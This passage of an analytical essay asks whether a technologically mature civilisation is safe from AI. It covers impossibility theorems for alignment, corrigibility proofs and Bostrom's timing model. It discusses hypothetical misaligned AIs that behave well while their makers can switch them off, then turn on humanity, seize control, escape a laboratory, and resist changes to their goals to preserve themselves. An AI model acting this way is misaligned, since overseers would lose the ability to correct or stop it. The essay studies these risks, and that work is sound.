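The narrow reading guarantees nothing about alignment. A civilisation might have almost perfect factories even if no reliable alignment method was possible, or if one was possible but nobody had found it. Great productivity would not make the alignment tax low either, because the tax is the cost of an aligned AI relative to an unaligned one, and better factories may lower the cost of both. Since AI's aims aren't part of the definition, it also can't guarantee that anyone has used a method on every dangerous AI, or used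 it to instil good aims.

On the broad reading, a mature civilisation knows how to choose an AI's aims, so a method for doing so must exist. It is less clear that the method would be fast enough to compete. A civilisation close to the limits of what is feasible might have the most efficient method anyone could devise and still be slow enough for a reckless rival to win a race. Knowing the method also doesn't ensure that people use it, since the twenty-first company's director could own the manual and ignore it. A would-be slave-owner could also use the manual as effectively as anyone else.

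The outcome reading keeps the broad reading's requirement that someone know a method for aligning AI, and adds a requirement about the AIs in power. The method could still be expensive. The AIs in power might have been enormously expensive to align, or their makers might have known a method, found it too expensive, and ended up with aligned AIs by luck without using it.

The outcome reading also covers only AIs that hold power, not every AI that could take it. Imagine a mature civilisation in which humans make all the important decisions and keep one misaligned superintelligence locked in a laboratory. This civilisation meets the definition because no AI holds power there, but it is still in danger if the superintelligence can get out. Where AIs do hold power, the definition requires their aims to be good but doesn't restrict the aims of any AI that might challenge them.

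So safety follows by definition only on the outcome reading, and only while the present arrangement lasts. A stricter definition could close this gap by requiring good aims in every AI able to take power, now and later, but it would still leave out accidents and conflicts among such AIs. Großmann argues that alignment does not automatically carry over from individual systems to groups, just as excellent researchers may not make an excellent team.

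### An argument that changes the meaning of "mature"

Because one term has all these readings, a persuasive but faulty argument is easy to construct:

1. Superintelligent AI poses little existential risk to any technologically mature civilisation.
2. Any civilisation with productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum is technologically mature.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses little existential risk to any civilisation with productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum.

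The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises in the same sense must accept the conclusion. Premise 1 is close to true by definition on the outcome reading, and premise 2 is true by definition on the narrow reading, but no single reading makes both true by definition. If "mature" has the outcome reading throughout, premise 2 is false, because Birch has the productivity and control but a badly aimed AI is in charge. If it has the narrow reading throughout, premise 1 assumes what the argument was meant to prove.

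The broad reading doesn't fix the argument. Premise 2 would then depend on the claim that a civilisation can't be highly productive without alignment know-how, which may not hold for Birch. Premise 1 would need some reason to expect people to use that know-how well.

Using a word in two senses like this is the fallacy of equivocation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example that the end of life is death, and happiness is the end of life, so death is happiness. "End" means finish in one premise and purpose in the other. The shift in "mature" is harder to notice because its meanings overlap. All three readings involve highly advanced technology, and a reader who pictures a mature civilisation probably pictures a well-run one.

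The encyclopedia also describes a form of begging the question that fits the narrow version. If people disagree about whether capital punishment is murder, someone who argues that it is wrong because it is murder assumes the disputed point. Calling Birch "mature" and inferring that its AI must be safe would be the same mistake.

In practice, people are likely to make this argument in separate steps. Someone might rely on the technological completion conjecture to expect that continued research will bring humanity to maturity, and then recall that mature civilisations are safe. The conjecture is about capabilities, so at most it supports the expectation that humanity will learn how to align AI, if that is possible. It gives no assurance about which aims the AIs in power will have.

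*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay about dangerous inventions, links maturity with safety without committing the fallacy. It openly assumes that technological maturity is desirable and stable, although the path there may be dangerous. It restates this assumption as the claim that we would be safe if we discovered every possible technology at once, with "technology" defined broadly to include ideas about coordination and insight. Stating the assumption openly makes its weak point easy to find. People could discover how to coordinate and still not do it, so the discoveries alone could not guarantee the safety that the essay assumes.

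### Defining maturity to include safety

A defender could reply that they may define "technological maturity" as they like. If they explicitly adopted the outcome reading, used it everywhere and gave up premise 2, their position would be consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) calls a definition stipulative if it gives a term a meaning without any commitment to earlier usage, so they could accept that Bostrom's own definition fits the narrow reading better.

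The defender might also say that the new meaning is more useful. The encyclopedia describes a kind of definition called an explication, which keeps some central uses of a term and changes others for a particular purpose. People planning for the long term need a name for the condition they hope to reach, and "mature" is a natural choice, since we don't usually call a person mature merely for being strong and owning good tools. If everyone understood the word this way, "let us aim for technological maturity" would be sound advice, but on the narrow reading it might encourage someone to build Birch.

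But a stipulation can't show how the world will go. To use the encyclopedia's example, if we define a "raimex" as a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, then raimexes are certainly rational, but we haven't learned whether any exist or whether our neighbour is one. The encyclopedia's general test, conservativeness, is that a stipulative definition should not let us establish essentially new claims in the language we had before. So we can't establish by definition that Birch, or any civilisation with Birch's technology, is safe from its AI.

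When technological maturity is defined to include solved alignment, "mature civilisations face little risk from AI" means "civilisations with nearly perfect technology, whose powerful AIs are aligned with good aims, face little risk from AI". Hardly anyone would dispute that, because the definition already includes safety. But few people would find it comforting, since it leaves open whether any civilisation will ever become mature.

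The outcome reading moves the risk of badly aimed AI outside the definition of maturity but does not reduce it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80 per cent chance that Earth-originating intelligent life will achieve nearly perfect productivity and control over nature, and that, if it does, there is an even chance that the AIs in power will have good aims. Assume, for simplicity, that it will also have the know-how the outcome reading requires. On the narrow reading, maturity is 80 per cent likely, and half of that probability belongs to futures like Birch. On the outcome reading, maturity is only 40 per cent likely, because it requires the AIs in power to have good aims. On both readings, there is a 40 per cent chance of such advanced technology under badly aimed AI.

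The stipulation would also disrupt Bostrom's classification of catastrophes. On the outcome reading, Birch would never reach maturity, so it could not count as a flawed realization. It would not count as extinction either. It would have to count as permanent stagnation, like a world regime that bans new inventions, even though its AI was launching probes to other galaxies. A defender of the stipulation could redraw the classes to avoid this, but would still have to estimate how likely a civilisation is to end up like Birch.

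## Whether a reliable method of alignment is possible at all

On the broad reading, a mature civilisation knows how to choose an AI's aims. This reading only makes sense if a reliable method could exist, because nobody can know how to do the impossible. A reliable method need not be perfect. Most alignment researchers would be very happy with one that failed on one AI in a trillion, even if someone had proved that no method could succeed every time.

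### The technological completion conjecture

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is that, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, all important basic capabilities "that could be obtained through some possible technology will be obtained". A possible technology here is one consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

The idea behind it is that neglected research tends to get easier. If nobody funds a technology, people may get the same capability by another route, or better instruments and understanding may eventually make the technology possible to develop with very little effort. Funding decisions would then affect when a capability arrives, but not whether it does.

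Bostrom points out that the conjecture is not true by definition and could be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop, however long people try. Or people might never develop a technology that is within their reach and is the only route to some capability, even though research continues.

Alignment could be an exception of either kind. Designs that work might be so rare that no search would ever find one. A civilisation could then be mature without a reliable method of alignment, since finding one would never have been feasible. Or a misaligned AI might take over, continue every other branch of research and have no reason to look for the method.

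Suppose that alignment is not an exception. Then someone will eventually be able to choose an AI's aims, provided that a method is possible, that this ability is an important basic capability, and that research never effectively ceases. The second condition seems likely to hold, since so much else would depend on AI. But whoever gains the ability need not be human, and may gain it too late to help. The conjecture would hold even if Birch's AI worked out the method a thousand years after seizing power. The conjecture also doesn't help establish the first condition, that a method is possible, which needs separate arguments.

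### Yudkowsky's textbook

Yudkowsky expects alignment to fail, but he thinks it is possible. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like ours or better, will kill everyone, yet he says that none of the difficulties he lists is impossible to overcome. He thinks that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work robustly in practice, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

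He compares this with a discovery about neural networks, in which each unit applies a simple function to its input before passing on the result. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that makes networks with many layers hard to train. The rectified linear unit, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, is simpler and works much better, but researchers took decades to discover and popularise it. Alignment may depend on equally simple ideas. But according to Yudkowsky, people normally find such ideas through repeated failure, and the first failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would leave nobody to try again.

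The textbook is a metaphor and gives no evidence that the simple ideas exist, but it shows that someone can think alignment nearly hopeless in practice without thinking it impossible. Yudkowsky also sets a low bar for success. He would accept a powerful AGI that had less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. A mature civilisation would need to do far better to last. Even if its AIs had only a one-in-a-million chance of ruining it each year, it would have about a 37 per cent chance of surviving a million years.

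### Preserving goals for millions of years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that this kind of durability is achievable. They claim that AGI would make it feasible to build an institution that faithfully pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They do not predict that anyone will build such an institution.

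Such an institution would first have to store its goal in enough detail. Writing is not very good for this. We cannot find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a new technology, because they did not write down enough of their views. An institution with AGI could instead store whole minds, such as emulations of its founders, or AIs that had spent a long time discussing with the founders how the goal applies to awkward cases. When a new dilemma came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of one of these minds and ask it.

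It would then have to keep the stored minds from decaying. Suppose each copy of a stored digit, a 0 or a 1, has an independent 1 per cent chance of flipping before the next inspection. If the institution keeps three copies and goes with the majority, it gets the digit wrong only when at least two have flipped. The chance of that is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³,

or about 3 in 10,000. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000. Engineers have more efficient codes than this, and similar methods can correct errors in computation as well as in storage. A meteor could destroy every copy in one building at once, so the institution would also keep copies far apart and replace any that it lost.

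But a computer that never makes an error can still run an AI whose aims change. An AI has to learn about the world to act in it, and what it learns may alter its values or its understanding of the concepts that define its goal. The third step is therefore to check the AIs continually. The institution could regularly reset them to a well-tested state, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and inspect their internal workings for signs of disloyalty. Before a big decision, it could start several copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders, and see whether they agreed. If some argument kept corrupting its AIs, it could forbid them to consider that argument, and at the extreme it could halt philosophy or even technological progress.

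One known gap in testing is that an AI might behave well until it sees something its testers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of a particular enormous number. The AI could check the factors by multiplying them, but the testers may have no practical way to find them. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest supervising an AI whenever it meets an unprecedented input, and searching its internal workings for any plan to behave differently when one appears.

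None of these steps explains how to align the first AI. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge that nobody has a solution yet, but they think a relatively easy version of the problem is probably solvable with enough time and investment. The AIs need only be about as capable as humans and share the founders' values closely enough, and they need not compete with unaligned AIs, because a dominant institution could ban those. The authors consider the arguments about storage and defence against outsiders solid, but are somewhat less certain about alignment and drift. If alignment is impossible, they expect misaligned AIs to end up ruling the world.

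The restriction to human-level AI matters a great deal at technological maturity, when superintelligence is within easy reach, because many of the checks rely on testers at least as capable as the AI they are testing. The paper mentions a possible ladder, in which several AIs with plenty of computing time check one slightly cleverer than any of them, but only as a hope.

The argument is better evidence that an AI could keep its aims than that anyone could choose them. Birch's AI, for example, could use the same techniques to make sure it never loses interest in pi.

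### Why no program can check every AI

The most mathematical argument that reliable alignment is impossible comes from computability theory, which studies what computers can and cannot do, however fast they are. If a theorem in this field ruled it out, no future technology would help.

The basic result concerns the halting problem, which is to determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly for every program and every input. Suppose someone claims to have written a perfect checker. We can then write a program called Contrary, which runs the checker on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. For example, if the checker predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever. The checker is always wrong about Contrary, so it isn't perfect.

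*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) extends this to harm. For any program T, one can build a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T finishes, harms people. The new program is harmful if and only if T finishes. Anyone with a perfect test for harmful programs could therefore use it to solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no such test exists.

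For example, a program could check each even number greater than 2 in turn and fire a missile if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists. To know whether the program is dangerous, we would have to know whether the conjecture is true. A perfect test for harm would have to settle every mathematical question that someone could build into a program in this way.

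Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how long their code is or what language they use. If some programs have the property and others don't, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. "Always acts as its makers intended" is a property of this kind, provided we can state precisely what the makers intended.

Real computers have limited memory, so in principle someone could check one by going through all its possible states. But a machine with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and even a civilisation with planet-sized computers could not go through them one at a time. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, add that the checker would have to be much larger than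 the machine it checked, and would then need a still larger machine to check it.

In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI. They recommend giving AIs different aims so that no single AI comes to dominate.

But Rice's theorem can't show that aligned AI is impossible, because it applies only to properties that some programs have and others lack. If no program could be aligned, a test that always answered "no" would be perfect. The theorem implies that we can't always pick out the aligned programs from all possible ones. It also doesn't show that any aligned program is useful, since a program that does nothing is harmless.

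The results also concern perfect tests. Alfonseca and colleagues say that, in the best case, we could make the error rate as small as we liked but never zero. Someone who wants a reliable method could accept such a small error rate.

### Building AIs that come with proofs

We may not need a test that works on every program, because we can choose which programs to build. Melo and colleagues accept that nobody can check arbitrary AIs. They propose starting from a few components and operations that provably have the property we want, and combining them only in ways that preserve it. Similarly, we know that a program that only adds even numbers together will give an even answer, however many it adds, and we don't need a general theory of programs to know this.

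Melo and colleagues also describe a filter, which assumes a computable "judge" that can determine whether any given output is acceptable. The system uses the judge to check each of the AI's outputs before releasing it, and replaces any that fail with a harmless one that passes. This works only if the AI always finishes its calculation, since otherwise there is no output to check. They therefore want AIs that are certain to stop, for instance because a counter cuts them off after a fixed number of steps.

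The filter guarantees that every output satisfies the judge, but someone would first have to write the judge, a program that recognises acceptable conduct in every situation. The proposal takes this program as given. There must also always be a harmless output to fall back on. A chatbot can decline to answer, but an AI that is landing an aeroplane cannot decline to land it. An earlier version of the work, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), says that making an AI halt does not make it aligned. It only makes it possible in principle for a computer to determine whether the AI is aligned.

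Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricted programs can help with superintelligence. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty must be able to run any program and must take the state of the world as its input. This argument seems hasty, because we can prove some things about even the most general machine. For example, a computer with no printer will never print anything, whatever program it runs. The harder question is whether we can prove enough about a machine with real power over the world.

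Verifying alignment gets harder if the AI rewrites itself. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that someone could verify one fixed, finite system at one moment. But he proves that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property will survive the next modification. Having a second AGI supervise the first would not solve this, because the second would need checking too. He concludes that a system can be lastingly certified as safe only if its behaviour has stopped evolving.

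Gumbau Mezquita's conclusion seems stronger than his theorem supports. A chatbot could rewrite its own code every night to use the next greeting on a fixed list of polite ones. Its behaviour would keep changing, yet we could easily prove that it would never greet anyone rudely. He could reply that such a chatbot is not general. That is true, but his conclusion then depends on the claim that a superintelligence must be free to modify itself in any way, which the theorem does not show.

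In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) describe more precisely what a self-modifying AI would have to give up. They consider an automatic gate that approves or rejects each proposed update, and prove that no such gate can approve all the real improvements and nothing else. The proof resembles the one about Contrary. Someone can write an update that runs the gate on its own code, then behaves badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't solve the problem. The researchers also checked their main theorems with Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

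Either half of the requirement is easy to meet alone. For example, a gate that rejects every update never approves a bad one. A more useful gate approves an update only if it comes with a valid proof that it is an improvement. This gate makes no false approvals, but it rejects infinitely many real improvements. That may be a worthwhile trade-off for safety, since "improvement" could mean better conduct as well as greater skill, and a civilisation can survive the loss of some good ideas. It might even still be mature, because maturity only requires productivity close to the feasible maximum. But nobody has shown how much productivity it would lose by requiring proofs.

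The other option is to limit how long each update is tested. An update that runs the whole gate inside itself then takes too long and fails, so the trick no longer works. But Moser and colleagues show that even without trickery, an AI can lose abilities while its test score rises. Suppose an AI can do ten tasks, all too slowly for the test, so it scores 0. Each update makes the AI fast enough at one task to count but removes its ability to do another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, but it can do only five tasks instead of ten. An occasional longer test would reveal the loss. The researchers leave open how quickly such losses could grow if the AI adapted to the testing schedule.

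Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers a proof about a particular design. A corrigible agent is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. His agent has five objectives, in strict order of priority:

1. deferring to humans;
2. keeping its off switch usable;
3. telling the truth;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing its ordinary task.

The weights are far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for disobedience. Nayebi proves that, in a simple one-round game, an agent that pursues these objectives perfectly will always wait for human approval before it acts. If the agent has learned the objectives only approximately, its chance of failure stays below a limit that shrinks as the errors shrink. He extends the guarantee to longer interactions and to agents that create other agents. He also proves that nobody can always tell whether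 an arbitrary agent will stay corrigible after an attacker has modified it, though checking becomes practical if it covers only a limited number of steps.

The same paper contains a possibility proof for a chosen design and an impossibility proof for arbitrary ones. These proofs are compatible, but the possibility proof still depends on human oversight. A corrigible agent can do harm if its overseers approve harmful actions, and Nayebi's guarantee that humans benefit assumes that they switch the agent off whenever they should expect its action to make things worse. People overseeing a superintelligence may often be unable to tell when an action would do so.

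Großmann raises a similar difficulty for Guaranteed Safe AI, a proposal to combine a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe and a program that verifies whether an AI meets that specification. He agrees that the worst-case theorems do not rule out this approach for restricted systems, but points out that the guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. For instance, an AI might help to improve a protein interaction for a new medicine when an undiscovered pathogen relies on nearly the same interaction. The work looks harmless only because the model leaves out the pathogen. A mature civilisation would presumably have far better models of pathogens than we do, but it might find other superintelligences much harder to model.

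### Landry's argument from physical side effects

The philosopher Forrest Landry thinks that no model could be good enough. Remmelt Ellen explains his reasoning in *Forrest Landry on Jim Rutt show*, an online discussion. An AGI that maintained itself would need mines, factories and a constant supply of new parts. The parts would vary a little, and some would happen to affect their surroundings in ways that led to more parts like them. Those parts would become more common, whether or not any AI had planned it. Machines can operate in conditions that would kill us, and making them requires such conditions, so the environment would eventually become uninhabitable for humans. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

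Ellen does not think good aims would prevent this, because an AI would have to detect and correct the dangerous side effects of all its components, and the monitoring components would have side effects too. One commenter objects that an aligned AI with no rivals would foresee the problem and decide for itself what conditions on Earth should be. The commenter adds that it could also design a successor with error correction good enough to last until the heat death of the universe. Ellen replies that correcting flipped digits does not fix higher-level errors, such as a network having learned the wrong thing.

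Ellen is right about error correction, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make much the same point when they add other checks. But keeping people alive doesn't require complete control. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable without tracking individual air molecules. An AI whose goal was human survival could monitor the air, the water and people's health, and close any factory that threatened them. It might still detect some subtle danger too late. Ellen himself says the question is whether an AGI could have more control than it would need. He leaves out the formal reasoning and doesn't compare the two quantitatively, so his conclusion that AGI would *necessarily* cause human extinction does not follow from what he presents.

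Ellen also relies on the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the problem of controlling AI can be solved in principle. Yampolskiy notes that computer scientists normally check whether a problem is unsolvable before trying to solve it. Ellen compares alignment researchers to the inventors who kept building perpetual motion machines. Ellen also warns against trusting the confidence of a field's founders, citing David Hilbert, who was still declaring that mathematicians would secure the foundations of their subject after Kurt Gödel had found the theorem that defeated Hilbert's programme.

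This is a fair reason to study whether alignment is impossible, and a fair criticism of anyone who treats Yudkowsky's textbook as evidence. But the lack of a proof that alignment is possible doesn't show that it's impossible. Perpetual motion machines would break the laws of thermodynamics, and nobody has found a comparable law that an aligned superintelligence would break. Ellen acknowledges that flying machines once seemed impossible too.

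### If alignment proved impossible

The theorems rule out a perfect test for all possible AIs and show that anyone who insists on proofs will have to reject some good designs, but they leave open the possibility of a reliable way to build particular AIs. Optimists have working proofs for simple designs and plausible ways to keep an aim stable, but no method for a superintelligence. It seems more likely than not that some useful method is possible, if only by emulating a trustworthy person, though nobody knows whether that person's aims would survive if the emulation became vastly more intelligent.

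Suppose that no reliable method is possible. Taken literally, the broad reading would then imply that no civilisation could ever be mature, because none could have the required know-how. The safety-at-maturity claim would be true only because there could be no mature civilisations for it to apply to. A more sensible version of the broad reading would require a mature civilisation to know everything it could feasibly know about choosing an AI's aims. Such a civilisation might have a finished science of alignment whose main result was that no reliable method exists.

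Mathematicians have solved some problems by proving that what people were trying to do is impossible. For more than two thousand years people tried to construct, with only a compass and an unmarked ruler, a square with the same area as a given circle. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that nobody can. A mature civilisation might have "solved" alignment in the same way, by proving that no reliable method exists, and it would be no safer from a superintelligence that it had already built.

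If no reliable method of alignment is possible, a technologically mature civilization would at least know what not to try. If humans still ran it, they could take Carlsmith's option of avoiding superintelligent agents altogether. Birch's AI would have its own reason for caution, since it could not count on a new kind of mind to care about pi.

Perhaps people can reliably choose the aims of AIs, but only below some level of intelligence. A mature civilisation might know roughly where that level was, and it could still have members who wanted to build AIs above it.

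## How a misaligned AI could reach technological maturity

A civilisation like Birch could arise without anyone planning it. If its makers built a superintelligence with the wrong goal and lost control of it, the AI would have its own reasons to develop nearly every useful technology. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes an early version of this scenario, in which a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom describes the programmers' mistake as raising a subgoal to the status of a supergoal, because the machine treats the answer as its only goal when they presumably wanted it for some further purpose.

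Bostrom listed this story among the "bangs", his name at the time for sudden disasters in which Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct. That classification is slightly odd, since the calculating device comes from Earth and seems to be highly intelligent. His later definition of humanity covers machines of this kind, so under it intelligent life would have survived, with technology good enough to rebuild the solar system. The story would now count as a flawed realization, and its civilisation would be technologically mature or very close to it.

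### From the wrong goal to control

The makers of such an AI might see no sign of trouble for years. While they can still switch it off, Birch's AI may get the most digits of pi by doing useful work, because satisfied owners will buy it more computers. Bostrom warns that such good behavior lasts only while circumstances reward it. If the AI came to expect more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, it would turn against people at once, even though its goals had not changed. In his view, people might threaten the AI and would certainly be physical resources it could use.

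The AI would also need to be stronger than everyone else. Bostrom thinks an AI with open-ended goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence would have an enormous incentive to improve its mind, because being first might let it decide what happens to Earth-originating life and to every resource within reach. He doesn't think greater intelligence is always worth the resources it uses. The sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock.

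Some people who build AI distrust this way of reasoning. *Full speed ahead!*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, discusses an essay in which Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that people who don't work with AI systems every day badly underestimate how often clean-sounding stories turn out wrong and how hard it is to predict an AI's behaviour from first principles. Haggstrom replies that if Amodei's experience gives him reasons to expect the story to be wrong in ways that benefit humanity, he owes it to everyone to explain them.

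Amodei has a point, since Bostrom's argument assumes an agent that has a final goal and plans well, and a trained network might have no lasting goal or several that conflict. But the same messiness could also undermine scenarios that end well. And Bostrom claims only that many intelligent agents would probably seek certain means, such as resources and better technology, and accepts that we could not predict their particular plans. Amodei's doubts may make Birch less probable, which helps a defender of the safety-at-maturity claim a little. But they do not make Birch impossible, so they can't show that maturity includes good aims by definition.

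### Better technology for almost any purpose

Suppose Birch's AI has won control and faces no serious rivals. Bostrom describes better technology, at its simplest, as a more efficient way of turning given inputs into outputs that someone values. This is nearly the same as the "economic productivity" in his later definition of maturity. An AI that improves its technology for its own purposes is therefore moving towards maturity, even if no one else values the outputs.

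Bostrom recognises that a more efficient technology may not serve everyone's values. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the Luddite weavers whose skills they made obsolete may have had good reasons to oppose them. Faster algorithms would let Birch's AI compute more digits with the same computers, and better engineering would let it build more computers from the same matter and energy. Its makers might well object, as the weavers did, but the AI's factories would be no less efficient.

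Space travel would be useful for much the same reason. An AI would need to build and launch only one successful self-replicating probe to gradually colonise a large part of the observable universe, assuming nobody else lived there. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences around the planet and computers to plan how best to use it.

A very limited goal might not stop this expansion. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the AI would carry on if it had nothing better to do and using the resources sacrificed nothing it cared about. Impatience wouldn't necessarily stop an AI that already had probes, either. An AI that cares less about the distant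 future gives less weight to both the benefits of launching a probe then and the resources the launch would use, so the two effects roughly cancel.

Most of Bostrom's reasons why a ruling AI might neglect a technology are compatible with its civilisation being mature, because a mature civilisation only needs to have technologies within easy reach. Birch's AI has no use for a malaria cure, and it might have promised never to build some weapon, but it could develop either one quickly if it chose to. But Bostrom also suggests that an AI might discount the future so steeply that it never undertook long research projects, or that it might avoid a whole field of research for fear that the results would destabilise it. If the missing capabilities would take centuries to develop, its civilisation might never become mature.

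Otherwise Birch will meet Bostrom's definition, because its AI will have nearly the highest feasible productivity and control over nature, including over its makers.

The argument is weaker if the AI has rivals. Bostrom says that when superintelligences can't rule out other powerful agents, strategic considerations complicate their reasons in ways "we do not currently fully comprehend". Several misaligned AIs might develop weapons faster than a single dominant AI, which would have nobody to race against, but they might also wreck each other's factories. It is hard to say whether they would reach maturity sooner or later than Birch's AI, but competition alone would not give any of them kinder goals.

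### An AI with an alignment problem of its own

At some point Birch's AI may want to build a successor a thousand times cleverer than itself. It would then face the alignment problem its makers failed to solve. If it gets the successor's aims wrong, the successor may take over and use the solar system for something else.

It would have a strong reason to get them right. Bostrom argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has those goals in the future, so it has reason to prevent any change to them. This reason, which he calls goal-content integrity, applies only to final goals, since an agent that learns something new will often want to change its subgoals. For software, preserving final goals may be more basic than survival. A program that can copy itself or move to another machine doesn't need any particular copy to survive, as long as something continues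 to pursue the goal. Birch's AI could let a better calculator of pi replace it, but it would resist an upgrade that made it care about poetry instead.

Bostrom does not go on to discuss how such an AI would design its successors, but the argument seems to extend to them, because a successor that cared about poetry would be as useless for calculating pi as an altered version of the original.

Birch's AI is close to an ideal case of an agent that would keep its final goal, because the reasons Bostrom lists for changing one don't apply to it. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises so that others could safely make deals with it, or give up a goal that someone else disliked, but Birch's AI has no rivals whose trust or approval it needs. An agent might also want to become a different sort of agent, perhaps a compassionate one, or simplify a complicated goal to save memory. Birch's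 AI doesn't want to be compassionate, and its goal, "calculate more digits of pi", takes up hardly any memory.

A misaligned AI would also be better placed than its makers were to find an alignment method, if one exists. It would be far more intelligent than any human researcher and could run thousands of copies of itself as test subjects. If the method took ten years to carry out, the AI could wait ten years, because no company would be racing it.

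A misaligned AI might not need a fully general method for setting another AI's goals, however. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with humanlike values. An AI interested in pi might therefore pass on that interest with a technique that wouldn't work for kindness. An AI with a jumble of goals picked up in training might be able to copy them into another AI without understanding them well enough to build anything different. Neither AI would yet know how to build an AI with whatever goals it chose, as the broad reading requires.

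But a ruling AI would probably have uses for the general method too. It might find specialised machines for mining, defence and mathematics more efficient than copies of itself, and want to give each kind a different job without giving any of them a reason to rebel. If it found a way, Birch would be mature on the broad reading as well as the narrow one. Any humans still alive in Birch would be worse off, because every new machine would reliably serve the ruling AI's goal and they could no longer hope that a later generation would turn out kinder by accident.

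### Why the order of arrival matters

Alder and Birch could reach technological maturity with the same knowledge of alignment but acquire it at different times. If people learn how to choose an AI's aims before anyone builds a superintelligence, they can use the method on the first one. If a misaligned superintelligence comes first, it may discover the method and use it for its own purposes. We couldn't tell which of these had happened from a list of the technologies available at maturity.

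In 2002, Bostrom proposed a principle he called differential technological development. He thought it was probably impossible to stop people from developing a feasible technology with great commercial potential, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. But people can influence how quickly technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others. For example, he recommended promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

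His main example was molecular nanotechnology, which might allow someone to build tiny robots that reproduce by consuming organic matter. He expected a destructive robot to be considerably easier to design than a worldwide defence against such robots. If nobody intervened, the weapon would probably come first and leave the world vulnerable for a time. It would be better to deploy the defences before many independent powers could build the weapon.

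The principle only makes sense if protective and dangerous technologies can arrive in either order. If every superintelligence came with a reliable method of alignment, there would be no point in trying to develop the method first. The principle is therefore hard to reconcile with the idea that alignment comes automatically with capability. It is compatible with the broad reading, though, because that reading concerns what a mature civilisation knows, not when it learned it.

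The timing of an alignment solution may matter even more than the timing of a vaccine. People who survive the first wave of a pandemic can still use a vaccine that arrives late, but a method for choosing an AI's aims is of little use to people who no longer have access to the AI.

In 2002 Bostrom favoured getting superintelligence early. He thought we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, while its advice could reduce other risks and it could shorten the dangerous interval between nanotechnological weapons and defences. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless it was important to reach superintelligence by copying human brains, which nanotechnology would make much easier. This argument is strongest if superintelligence is about equally dangerous whenever it comes. If alignment research makes it safer over time, that is a reason to wait. In a 2026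 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom tries to balance this reason against the case for getting it early.

### The 2026 timing model

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. His calculations in this paper consider only the interests of people who are already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. In the simplest version, an average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. If a launch goes well, better medicine lowers everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a developed country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the probability that launching superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it now gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching it if

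(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true as long as x is below about 97 per cent.

Launching now and never launching are not the only options, and the next version of the model lets people wait. Let p₀ be the probability of catastrophe if they launch today, and suppose that safety research removes the same fraction, g, of the remaining risk each year. Let m₀ be the present yearly death rate, 1/40, and let m₁ be the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people will die before it happens. Bostrom finds that life expectancy is highest if the launch takes place after

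t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

years, where r = −ln(1 − g) is the continuous rate of progress that corresponds to g. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting does not help and people should launch at once.

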